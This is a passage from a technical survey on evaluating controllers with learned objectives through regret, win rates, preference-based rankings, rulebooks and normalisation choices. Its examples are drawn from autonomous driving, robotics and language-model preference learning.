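The average covers starting states and any randomness in the two runs. A value of one half means that neither controller wins more often.

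Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that comparison data can support without further assumptions. They study language models, so prompts take the place of starting states. They require a measure to rise with P, the probability that the judge prefers the model's output (a win), and to weight each case by how often it occurs. Only averages of h(P), where h is any strictly increasing function, meet both requirements.

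The result depends heavily on h. If h leaves P unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. If h is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and the logistic model is correct, the result is the average difference in score, which is minus the regret. Wins with probabilities of 99 and 99.99 per cent count almost equally in the ordinary win rate, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. The comparisons alone do not determine which h is right, so they do not determine the size of the loss.

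With several candidates, engineers can also report rank, which is one plus the number of candidates that beat the controller. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (2026) uses a related score for experts' judgments about which variables matter in a statistical model:

score of a = comparisons that a won / comparisons that included a

Both measures depend on the other candidates. A candidate that meets only weak opponents gets a high score, and adding ten near-copies of the best controller moves the second-best to twelfth place, even though its behaviour has not changed.

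The theory of dueling bandits defines regret itself in terms of comparisons. In each round, a learner picks two options, a and b, and observes only which one wins. Write q(i, j) for the probability that i beats j, and i* for the best option. The usual definitions of regret for one round are

strong regret = ½[q(i*, a) + q(i*, b)] − ½

weak regret = min[q(i*, a), q(i*, b)] − ½

An option ties with itself, so q(i*, i*) is one half. Strong regret is zero only if both choices are as good as the best option, and weak regret is zero if either is. Weak regret suits a service that lets a user take the better of two options. For a finished controller that competes against a fixed comparator, the corresponding figure is ½ − W, which cannot exceed one half however serious the failure.

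### How a high win rate can hide a severe loss

Suppose a controller beats its comparator in nine drives out of ten, gaining 1 point each time for a slightly smoother ride. In the tenth, the car hits a barrier and loses 1,000 points. The win rate is 90 per cent, and the average regret is (1,000 − 9)/10 = 99.1 points. If the car had instead arrived late in the tenth drive and lost 5 points, the win rate would be the same, but the average regret would be −0.4 points, so the controller would be better than its comparator.

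Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe the same problem in language models. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each and so wins on two of the three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of answers to the same prompt can always select the best available model, because those comparisons do not measure how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another.

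The limitation also applies to the active-learning method of El Hasnaouy and colleagues, which compares only trajectories from the same starting state. Average regret depends on whether a loss from one starting state outweighs a gain from another, which these comparisons cannot show.

The logistic model does not necessarily solve the problem. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choices have frequencies near 100 per cent, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgment for each pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

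Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five annotators gave over 25,000 such judgments, and reported that each took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain consistent information about strength of preference, though the test favoured the model trained on the same kind of data. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra unit of money has the same value.

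### Mistakes and cycles in human judgments

Random mistakes push a measured win rate towards one half. If a judge reverses each true preference with probability ε, the measured rate is

W measured = ε + (1 − 2ε)W

If the error rate ε is 20 per cent, a true win rate of 90 per cent appears as 74 per cent. As long as ε is below one half, the better controller still wins more often, and an engineer who knows ε can calculate the true win rate. In practice, mistakes are more likely when two outcomes are similar, so a single value of ε is only an approximation.

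Some training methods tolerate mistaken preferences but lose information about the size of differences in reward. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was better, and reversed 30 per cent of the training preferences. The usual logistic loss gave an accuracy of 66.2 per cent, while a loss that limits the influence of confident mistakes gave 82.2 per cent. With enough data, losses of this type recover the correct order but not the differences in reward. A reward model that is more robust to mistakes may therefore be less useful for measuring regret.

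Judgments can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This does not always mean that the judge is inconsistent. Consider three controllers whose drives vary at random, with three equally likely scores each:

| Controller | Possible scores | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B in 5 of 9 pairings |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C in 5 of 9 pairings |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A in 5 of 9 pairings |

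A judge who always prefers the higher score would still produce a cycle in which each of the three controllers loses to another more than half the time. All three have the same average value, so none has any regret relative to the others.

The logistic model cannot represent such a cycle, and it also constrains win rates when there is no cycle. Zhang and Ranganath note that if A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent, the model implies that A beats C about 78 per cent of the time. If the model is correct, the same policy has the highest win rate against every comparator; otherwise, the best policy may depend on the comparator.

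Cycles also make it unclear what "best" means in dueling regret. A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time, but there may not be one. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) warns that when there isn't, algorithms designed for a Condorcet winner can fail to find a Copeland winner, an option that beats the most opponents. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) instead uses the Borda winner, which has the highest average win rate against the others. "Best" can also mean the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any of them.

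These definitions can give different results even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time, and B beats C 99 per cent of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, and B's regret against A is only 0.01. But B is the Borda winner, because its average win rate is 74 per cent and A's is 51 per cent.

### When the right order is enough for improvement

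Nishimori and colleagues prove that a learned reward can improve a policy even if all its magnitudes are wrong. They call a learned reward rank-preserving if, whenever one action has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. Their controller maximises the learned reward r minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each action a by exp(r(a)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If r is rank-preserving, better actions get larger multipliers, so the new policy has a higher average true reward than the reference.

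The proof assumes that at least two actions differ in true reward and that the reference policy gives every action a nonzero probability. To guarantee that a reward learned from comparisons preserves the true ranking, Nishimori and colleagues also assume that people choose the truly better action more than half the time, that every pair of actions can appear in the data, and that the learned reward exactly minimises the expected loss. The guarantee does not fully extend to a finite dataset.

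A policy can improve on the reference policy and still have a large regret against the optimum. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 and learned rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the reference policy chooses each a third of the time. With β equal to 1, the average true reward rises from 0.37 to 0.48, but the regret against always choosing A is 0.52.

The result also applies to single choices when the reward ranks the actions themselves, but it may not hold when the reward ranks only the outcomes and the actions have random results. In the earlier choice between a certain B and an even gamble between A and C, the learned objective ranks the three outcomes correctly but would make the policy worse by moving it towards the gamble.

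### Rules with strict priorities

A lexicographic preference order puts some goals strictly above others. A car using one first compares trajectories by how badly they violate the most important rule, such as avoiding collisions. It considers the next rule, such as comfort, only to break ties.

When violations can take any value, no real-valued function can represent such an order, as Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) note in *Lexicographic Descent*. The function would need a separate interval of numbers for each level of collision severity, to hold the different levels of comfort. There are uncountably many levels of severity, but the number line can hold only countably many separate intervals. The order also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no improvement in comfort can compensate for even a tiny increase in the probability of a collision.

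A weighted sum with a very large weight on collisions only approximates the ordering, since a large enough gain in comfort will outweigh a small enough collision. Penlington and colleagues increase the relative weight of the more important rules step by step during optimisation. The sum eventually orders any two given trajectories correctly, but in general no single choice of finite weights works for all pairs.

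Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, allow some priorities to remain open. A rulebook is a set of rules, each of which measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with a ranking of the rules that may be incomplete. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. In one of their examples, a car has four ways to deal with an obstacle:

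| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rulebook gives the highest priority to getting past the obstacle and the lowest to keeping the path short. It does not rank lane keeping against clearance. Path c is therefore better than d, and a is the worst, but b is not comparable with c or d. A car that takes d has made a mistake, because c was available. The regret of taking b instead of c is undefined until someone decides whether lane keeping or clearance matters more.

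When the preference order is incomplete, a natural requirement is that no available policy is strictly better than the one chosen. This is hard to apply when outcomes are random. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, consider a pollinating robot with four outcomes, where p₁ is best, p₄ is worst, and p₂ and p₃ are not comparable. They compare policies by their probabilities of reaching certain sets of outcomes, and describe several ways to choose the sets.

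The choice of order can reverse which policy ranks higher. Suppose policy X has probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 for p₁ to p₄, and policy Y has an even chance of p₁ or p₄. The "weak" order compares, for each outcome, how likely each policy is to do at least as well. It ranks Y higher, because Y reaches p₁ more often and the other comparisons are ties. The "weak*" order compares how likely each policy is to avoid each outcome and everything worse. It ranks X higher, because X avoids p₄ more often and the other comparisons are ties.

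### Turning rules into a reward, and reporting each rule

If each rule is simply satisfied or violated, N rules in strict order of priority give only 2ᴺ classes of trajectory, and a single number can rank them. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, construct such a reward. Each rule i has a robustness ρᵢ, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule with a margin and negative if the trajectory violates it. The reward is

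R = Σ [aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N], summed over i = 1, …, N

where step(ρᵢ) is 0 if ρᵢ is negative and 1 otherwise, a is greater than 2, and every ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2. The first term makes each rule worth more than all the lower-priority rules together. The second breaks ties by the average margin.

Veer and colleagues used a value of 2.01 for a. With three rules, the first terms are worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Satisfying only the first rule earns 8.12, which is 2.07 more than satisfying the other two. The tie-breaking terms can differ by at most 2.01, so they cannot reverse the order. For planning, Veer and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve so that the optimiser can use gradients. This makes the order approximate when a trajectory only just satisfies or violates a rule.

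Differences in this reward are not a meaningful measure of loss. Ignoring the tie-breaking terms, a trajectory that satisfies only the first rule beats one that satisfies only the other two by 2.07 if a is 2.01 and by 890 if a is 10, although both values of a rank the classes identically. Averaging the reward over random outcomes is also risky. With a at 2.01, a planner that maximised the average would accept up to a 49 per cent chance of violating the first rule to satisfy the second, because 0.49 × 8.12 is less than 4.04. Veer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the other vehicles' future movements are known.

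Engineers can instead report the loss separately for each rule. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule i a measure of risk, qᵢ(π), and an acceptable level, γᵢ. The excess risk of policy π is

eᵢ(π) = max(qᵢ(π) − γᵢ, 0)

so all policies within the acceptable level count as equally good on that rule. The algorithm considers the rules in order of priority. At each level it discards policies that it can show to be worse, and it reports an upper limit on how far its best excess risk is from the lowest one possible among the policies that remained. These limits are valid even if the search stops early, but they require a known bound on how quickly risk can change from one policy to a similar one.

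Such a report has to keep the rules in order of priority. Suppose that a controller's excess risks for collisions, following distance and comfort are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, and the comparator's are 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The controller is worse, because the two tie on collisions and following distance has priority over comfort. Adding the differences of 0, 0.2 and −0.4 would give −0.2, wrongly ranking the controller as better.

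## Choosing the comparator and the scale

One controller can have very different regrets against different comparators. If a delivery van's controller has an average true cost of 12, its regret is 12 minus the comparator's average true cost.

| Comparator | Comparator's true cost | Controller's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan in hindsight | 9 | 3 |
| True optimum | 10 | 2 |
| Best policy in a restricted class | 11 | 1 |
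| Same planner with the true cost | 13 | −1 |
| Reference policy | 20 | −8 |

The comparator does not affect which of two controllers has the lower regret, as long as both face the same tests, because it shifts both regrets by the same amount. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on this. It defines the regret of a policy learned from demonstrations as the optimal value of a starting state minus the policy's value there, averaged over starting states. The optimal value does not depend on which demonstrations the learner asks for, so minimising regret is the same as maximising the learned policy's average return. The comparator does matter when engineers want to know whether a loss is large and whether they could have avoided it.

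### What each comparator counts as a loss

The true optimum is the policy with the highest J among all policies that act only on the information available at the time. Regret against it is never negative and includes every loss, whether from a wrong objective, an inaccurate model, a short horizon or an unfinished search. In a small problem with known dynamics, dynamic programming finds the optimum by working backwards from the end of the task. This is not feasible for most robots. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that the dynamics may be unknown and that reinforcement learning may fail to converge. Engineers then have to measure regret against the best policy they have found, and a controller that beats it has negative regret. Using a proven lower limit on the cost instead avoids negative values and gives an upper limit on the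 regret. If no policy can have a cost below 8, the van's regret against the optimum is at most 4.

Engineers may be limited to one class of policies, such as a particular planner with any weights in its cost function. Regret against the best policy in that class leaves out the losses that no choice of weights could prevent. Jain and colleagues found their substitute costs by searching for this comparator among 85 candidate sets of weights. *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (2025) also defines the best weights for its planner as those with the lowest true cost, and suggests finding them with Bayesian optimisation or an evolutionary algorithm. Regret cannot be negative if the controller belongs to the class and the search finds the best policy in it, but 85 trials do not guarantee finding that policy.

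Some comparators discourage certain policies without ruling them out. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies language models that generate several answers and favour the ones with a high learned reward. It considers the gap to the policy with the highest true reward r*, and also the gap to the policy that maximises

average r* − (1/β) KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a reference policy, and a small β penalises departures heavily. The second comparator receives less true reward than it could because it is kept close to the reference. A policy that departs further may therefore receive more true reward than the comparator and have negative regret.

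Running the same planner with the true cost is meant to isolate the effect of the learned objective, because both controllers have the same model, horizon and search method. The experiment with the three masses used this comparator, which is easy to compute because it only requires running the planner again. But a flawed planner may achieve a lower true cost by optimising a different one. In the lane-changing example of Jain and colleagues, optimising a substitute reduced the true cost by 86 per cent.

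The same effect appeared in two other driving scenarios. In one, the car has to merge to the right past another car. With the true cost, the planner's search gets stuck in a local optimum and the car stays in the left lane. A substitute cost made the car slow down and merge behind the other car, which reduced the true cost by 24 per cent. In the other scenario, a slow car straddles the lane line and will soon move into one of the two lanes. The planner does not account for information it will gain later, so with the true cost the car brakes and picks a lane arbitrarily. A substitute cost made it keep its speed until the other car had moved into a lane, which reduced the true cost by 49 per cent.

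As fractions of the comparator's cost, the regrets in these three scenarios are −0.86, −0.24 and −0.49, but these values depend on how high the comparator's cost is. If the comparator's cost in the lane-changing scenario is 100, the substitute's cost is 14 and the regret is −86. Adding a learned terminal cost to the comparator would lower its cost to 40 and change the regret to −26, with no change in the controller under test. If a planner's output did not depend on its cost function, every learned objective would have a regret of zero.

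A reference policy is usually the controller already in use, a human driver or the policy that produced the training data. Regret against it is negative if the new controller is an improvement. Running the reference policy is often enough to compute its value, and recordings may be enough if they cover the same tests. However, a weak reference makes the new controller look good, and the weakness may have little to do with the reference policy's decisions. Dauner and colleagues found that replaying the human driver's recorded path on nuPlan does not earn a perfect closed-loop score. This is partly because the low-level controller that steers the car sometimes lets it drift off the path. Their own planner, which accounts for this drift when scoring its proposals, matched or beat the replay. That result is fair for the complete system, but it doesn't show that the planner makes better decisions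 than the human driver.

The best plan in hindsight uses information that the controller did not have. Suppose the van meets a slow car that is equally likely to move left or right. Committing to a lane at once has a cost of 9 if the lane stays clear and 15 if it doesn't, for an average of 12. Waiting to see what the other car does always has a cost of 10. Waiting is the best policy, but the best plan in hindsight is to commit to the clear lane, at a cost of 9. The best policy therefore has a regret of 1 in every run, although it makes no mistake. Committing at once has an average regret of 3, but it has no regret in the half of the runs where the chosen lane stays clear.

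Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, compute this comparator by recording what the other road users did and scoring alternative plans against the recording. This assumes that the others would have behaved the same way whatever the robot did, so the best plan in hindsight may not have been achievable. Regret can also be negative if the search covers only a fixed list of plans that does not include the one the robot carried out.

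When regrets are averaged, negative values can hide losses. A controller that loses 5 from one starting state and gains 5 from another has an average regret of zero. Replacing negative values with zero would raise the average to 2.5. This higher average measures only the losses, so it should not be reported as the difference in average value.

### Dividing by the optimum, the range or a reference gap

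A regret of 2 means little without a scale. Write C for the controller's true cost, C* for the best achievable cost, and C_ref and C_worst for the costs of the reference policy and the worst policy. Three common measures are

ratio = C / C*

range-normalised regret = (C − C*) / (C_worst − C*)

reference-normalised regret = (C − C*) / (C_ref − C*)

In the van example, the best cost is 10, the controller's is 12 and the reference policy's is 20. Let the worst be 110.

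| Measure | Original costs | 90 added to every cost | Every cost multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Range-normalised regret | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reference-normalised regret | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The extra 90 could be a toll that the van has to pay on every route. The toll doesn't change any decision, but it reduces the controller's excess cost from 20 per cent of the optimum to 2 per cent. Preferences determine neither the zero point nor the unit of utility, so the difference and the ratio both depend on an arbitrary choice, while the last two measures do not.

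A ratio is still reasonable when zero cost has a clear meaning. Costs in the first experiment with the masses were multiples of the comparator's average, and zero meant resting at the target without using force. The ratio is harder to use when values can be positive or negative. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, define relative regret as 1 minus the ratio of the true reward obtained to the best possible reward. They invert the ratio when rewards are negative, and note that rewards of both signs need a different normalisation.

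Computer scientists have the same problem when they judge algorithms that find approximate solutions. A vertex cover is a set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every link. The remaining points form an independent set, in which no two points are linked, so finding a small cover is the same task as finding a large independent set. Suppose the smallest cover of a 100-point network has 90 points and an algorithm finds one with 95. The cover is less than 6 per cent too large, but the independent set is half the largest possible size, with 5 points instead of 10.

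Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, report a proof that no measure based only on the achieved value and the optimal value can avoid such inconsistencies. They therefore add a third number, the value of the worst solution. Their differential ratio is the distance from the worst solution to the one found, divided by the distance from the worst to the best. This ratio equals 1 minus the range-normalised regret. The worst cover contains all 100 points and the worst independent set contains none, so the ratio is 5/10 for both versions of the task. The ratio for the van is 98/100.

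Finding the worst value can be difficult. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Its worst solution is the longest tour, which Ausiello and Paschos note is as hard to find as the shortest. For a controller, the worst policy is one designed to do as much damage as possible.

The range is also sensitive to that one policy. Suppose a new version of the van's simulator includes a bridge without railings, and driving off it has a cost of 10,010. The range grows from 100 to 10,000, and the controller's range-normalised regret falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. The regret of a poor controller with a cost of 60 falls from 0.5 to 0.005. Neither controller goes near the bridge, and both drive exactly as before. If costs are unbounded, the range is infinite and the measure is useless.

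The reference-normalised regret stays at 0.2 when the bridge appears. It is also easy to interpret, because 0 means optimal and 1 means as good as the reference policy. The van's controller has closed 80 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and the optimum. The measure's weakness is that this gap can be very small. If the reference policy cost 10.5, the same controller would have a normalised regret of 4. If the reference policy were optimal, the measure would be undefined.

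*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper, considers alternatives to normalising by the range when putting different people's utilities, or different moral theories, on a common scale. It quotes Amartya Sen's objection that setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 is no fairer than other equally symmetrical rules. Andrew Sepielli similarly asks why we should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and maximum. The paper tentatively favours equalising the variance, which depends on all the options.

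A controller's regret could be divided by the standard deviation of cost across policies. If 999 policies have similar costs and one costs about 10,000 more, the standard deviation is only about 316, so a single very costly policy distorts this scale much less than it distorts the range. But the standard deviation depends on which policies are included and how they are weighted, and there is no obvious way to choose either. The range depends only on the best and worst policies, so adding policies with costs between those two does not change it.

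### The range or the size of the reward function

The scale can also come from the reward function alone, using a measure of its size such as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared rewards over all transitions. Doubling the rewards doubles both the norm and the regret, so dividing regret by the norm removes the arbitrary unit. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that is proportional to this norm in their work on EPIC, a method for comparing reward functions.

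Skalse and colleagues argue for dividing regret by the range. A loss matters in relation to how much reward was at stake, which the norm does not measure. Suppose a controller chooses once between rewards of 1,000 and 1,001, and picks the first. It has lost as much as it could, so its range-normalised regret is 1. Dividing by the norm of the reward function, about 1,415, gives 0.0007. Skalse and colleagues point out that the norm can be arbitrarily large while the range is arbitrarily small, so a limit on regret relative to the norm may allow a controller to lose almost everything it could.

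Subtracting the average reward first would fix this example, but would not help if the reward function gave a million points to a transition that never happens. The norm would include that reward even though no policy can collect it, whereas the range depends only on what policies can achieve under the actual dynamics.

The objection does not apply to every norm. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range is itself a norm once one removes differences due to potential shaping and redistribution. It doubles when the rewards double, is zero only if all policies are equally good, and, for a sum of two reward functions, is never more than the sum of their ranges. The choice is therefore between a measure of size that accounts for the dynamics and one that does not.

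Ignoring the dynamics makes the L2 norm easier to compute than the range. It requires only the rewards, whereas the range requires solving two planning problems, one for the best policy and one for the worst. The norm also stays the same when the environment changes. The limit proved by Gleave and colleagues holds even for unseen dynamics, provided that the transitions engineers use to compare the reward functions cover those that the optimal policies would meet.

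In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the learned reward wrongly ranks C above B, which does no harm until the best option, A, becomes unreachable. Suppose the true utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.1 and 0. Without A, the controller goes to C instead of B and loses 0.1. The range of reachable utilities is also 0.1, so the range-normalised regret is 1, the maximum. Dividing the loss by the norm of all three utilities, which is about 1, gives about 0.1. Both figures are useful because the controller did as badly as it could in the new environment, but little was at stake compared with the choices it had before.

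In an environment where the next state is random whatever the controller does, all policies have the same value. Regret and the range are then both zero, so their ratio is undefined. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the other side of their inequality by the range instead of dividing regret by it.

A regret figure scaled by a norm also depends on the choice of norm. If a utility function gives equal weight to four features, each weight is 0.25 when the weights must sum to 1, but 0.5 when their squares must sum to 1. The second normalisation doubles every utility and therefore every regret. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses both normalisations because different learning algorithms need different ones. With d features, converting an error limit from one to the other introduces a factor of √d. For judging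 a controller in one known environment, the range is the better scale if the worst policy is realistic. For comparing environments, a fixed unit better shows how much was at stake.

### Comparing failures in different scenarios

In a driving test with hundreds of scenarios, dividing the regret in each scenario by that scenario's own range can hide which failures are the most serious. A scratch would count as much as a fatal crash if each were the worst possible outcome in its scenario. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also argues against a separate scale for each decision. When decisions take several moral theories into account, separate scales can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

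Nakamura and colleagues use probabilities instead. They want to find cases in which a robot acted badly because it wrongly predicted what people would do. In one simulated scenario, a car predicts that a stopped truck will accelerate, starts to change lanes and collides. In another, the car swerves aggressively to avoid traffic at an intersection. The regret in hindsight is 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve, so the collision appears slightly less serious.

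To put the two on a common scale, Nakamura and colleagues extend the logistic model from two options to many. Let R(a) be the reward of plan a, given what the other drivers actually did. The probability of choosing plan a is

P(a) = exp(R(a)) / Σ exp(R(a′)), summed over all candidate plans a′

and the generalised regret is

max P(a) − P(plan carried out)

The collision now scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the decision that led to the collision was more severely suboptimal, but the formula suggests another reason for the difference. A plan that is 11.4 points worse than the best has about one ninety-thousandth of the best plan's probability. The second term is therefore almost zero in both scenarios, and each score is almost equal to the probability of the best plan. The swerve scores lower because more of the probability went to other good plans. The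 scores hardly depend on how bad the car's own plan was, and would be almost the same if it were 1,000 points worse than the best.

The generalised regret also depends on the list of candidate plans. If the best plan appeared twice, its probability would be split between the two copies and the score would fall. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the score, but rescaling the rewards does. If the car takes the worse of two candidate plans whose rewards differ by one point, the score is 0.46, and doubling the rewards raises it to 0.76. The score is useful for finding clear mistakes, but it does not measure how much value the car loses by making them.

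Nakamura and colleagues tested the new scale on 96 simulated driving scenarios of 20 seconds each. The robot car used a neural network to predict the other drivers' movements and an MPC with a hand-tuned reward for progress, lane keeping, smooth control and avoiding collisions. Of the 20 scenarios that scored highest on the new scale, 19 were also in the top 20 by ordinary regret, but only 7 were in the top 20 by prediction error. In one scenario with a high prediction error, most of the error came from a distant car that had no effect on the robot car's decisions.

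They then used the scores to choose training data. They set aside 20 scenarios for testing, of which three had high regret, and retrained part of the prediction network on different selections from the other 76. The 20 scenarios with the highest regret made up 23 per cent of the data by their figures, although 20 out of 76 is 26 per cent. The results for the three high-regret test scenarios, averaged over three training runs, were:

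| Scenarios used for retraining | Collision cost | Generalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.829 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.489 | 0.019 |
| 20 at random | 7.209 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.763 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.176 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the high-regret scenarios reduced the collision cost by 65 per cent and regret by 53 per cent. Retraining on a random selection reduced regret by just as much, so only the collision cost supports choosing high-regret data. That cost was still about three times as high as with all the data, though Nakamura and colleagues call the result competitive. With only three test scenarios, these differences are suggestive at best.

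The method also works for planners that have no reward function. Nakamura and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot whose neural network generates likely movements for itself and a nearby pedestrian. They estimated the probability of the robot's movement given what the pedestrian actually did. The score was 0.307 when a wrong prediction brought the robot too close to the pedestrian, 0.053 when the prediction was wrong but harmless, and 0.078 when it was correct.

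The main limitation for a controller with a learned objective is that the score is calculated from the planner's own reward or probabilities. Nakamura and colleagues assume the planner is optimal under the reward it has, because they want to detect wrong predictions. A controller that predicts everything correctly and perfectly optimises a wrong reward will score zero, however badly it behaves, like the delivery van that took the ring road. To detect such errors, engineers would have to compute R(a) from the true objective or ask people to judge the alternative plans.

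### Scores that do not carry over to new environments

When the true objective is a weighted sum of features, engineers can try to avoid choosing a comparator and scale by comparing the learned weights with the true ones. A common measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Alignment doesn't depend on the environment, which looks like an advantage over regret.

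Wilde and Alonso-Mora compare two estimates of a user's weights for a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and has a limited turning circle. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an alignment of 0.98. With one destination, A's regret is 0.08 and B's is 0.52. With another, A's regret is 0.17 and B's is zero. Alignment therefore cannot distinguish the two estimates, and their ranking by regret depends on the destination.

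A planner's path does not vary smoothly with the weights. A wide range of weights may produce the same path around an obstacle, until a small further change sends the vehicle round the other side. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large for any alignment below 1, and that a good result in one environment guarantees nothing about the worst case in another.

These are worst cases, so the paper also measures how often the problem occurs in three simulated tasks. For each task, it draws 100 random sets of weights and treats some as the true weights and all of them as estimates. Relative reward is the true reward obtained as a fraction of the best possible. The table gives its average correlation with alignment and with relative reward in a different environment.

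| Task | Correlation with alignment | Correlation with relative reward elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating near people | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Alignment was a poor predictor in all three tasks. Reward in one environment predicted reward in another fairly well for the drinks robot. The driving results are better than the table suggests, because the average rank correlation was 0.76, so good estimates tended to remain good in new driving environments even though the size of the loss changed. The correlations varied widely between users and environments, and some were negative. The experiment used random weights instead of learned ones, and most were far from the true weights, so the figures may not apply to the small differences between well-trained objectives.

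Jain and colleagues had a similar problem with their substitute costs. In the lane-changing and merging scenarios, weights tuned from a single starting state also did better than the true cost on 24 new ones. In the scenario with the undecided driver, weights tuned on fewer than five starting states often did worse than the true cost on new states, so regret that was negative in training became positive in testing. With more than five, the substitute was consistently better. Wilde and Alonso-Mora likewise recommend testing in several environments. They suggest choosing difficult ones, because the results might put a limit on the error in other environments, which random tests cannot do.

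## Where the regret comes from: the objective, the model and the optimiser

Simple algebra splits a controller's regret into losses due to the learned objective, the dynamics model and the optimiser, though not always cleanly. Engineers cannot tell from the total regret alone which of these parts to repair.

### Three terms that add up to the regret

Write π* for the true optimum and π̂ for the controller under test. Adding and subtracting their values under the learned objective gives

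J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned objective undervalues the true optimum. The second is the optimiser's shortfall, which is the true optimum's score on the learned objective minus the controller's. The third is the amount by which the learned objective overvalues the chosen controller. If the optimisation is perfect, no policy scores higher than π̂ on the learned objective, so the shortfall is zero or negative.

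For the delivery van and its two learned objectives, P and Q, the terms are:

| Objective | Undervaluation of the river road | Optimiser's shortfall | Overvaluation of the chosen route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Neither row includes the score for the town centre. The sum includes only errors about the best policy and the chosen policy, but errors about other policies can affect which one the controller chooses.

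A medical example shows how undervaluation can arise. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) studies policies that decide which tests a patient should have and are rewarded for reducing uncertainty about the diagnosis. In its illustration, doctors have taken spinal fluid mainly from patients at high risk of Alzheimer's disease, so there are few records of the test. The predictions of a model fitted to those records remain uncertain even when a test result is included, which makes the test look less informative than it is. Choosing a policy by this reward can therefore miss the best one.

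The identity also gives an upper bound on the regret. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that if the learned objective is within ε of the true value for every policy and the optimisation is perfect, the regret is at most 2ε. The largest error of objective P is 2, so the bound is 4. The actual regret is 3.

### Putting both objectives on the same scale

The identity holds even if Ĵ has arbitrary units, but the identity's terms are then meaningless. Adding 100 to all of P's scores changes no decision, but the three terms become −98, −1 and 102, which still add up to 3.

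Before interpreting the terms, engineers therefore have to put the two objectives on a common scale, which comparisons do not supply. One solution is to rescale the learned objective so that it agrees with the true one about two reference outcomes. The choice of references affects the result:

| P agrees with the true values of | Undervaluation | Shortfall | Overvaluation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
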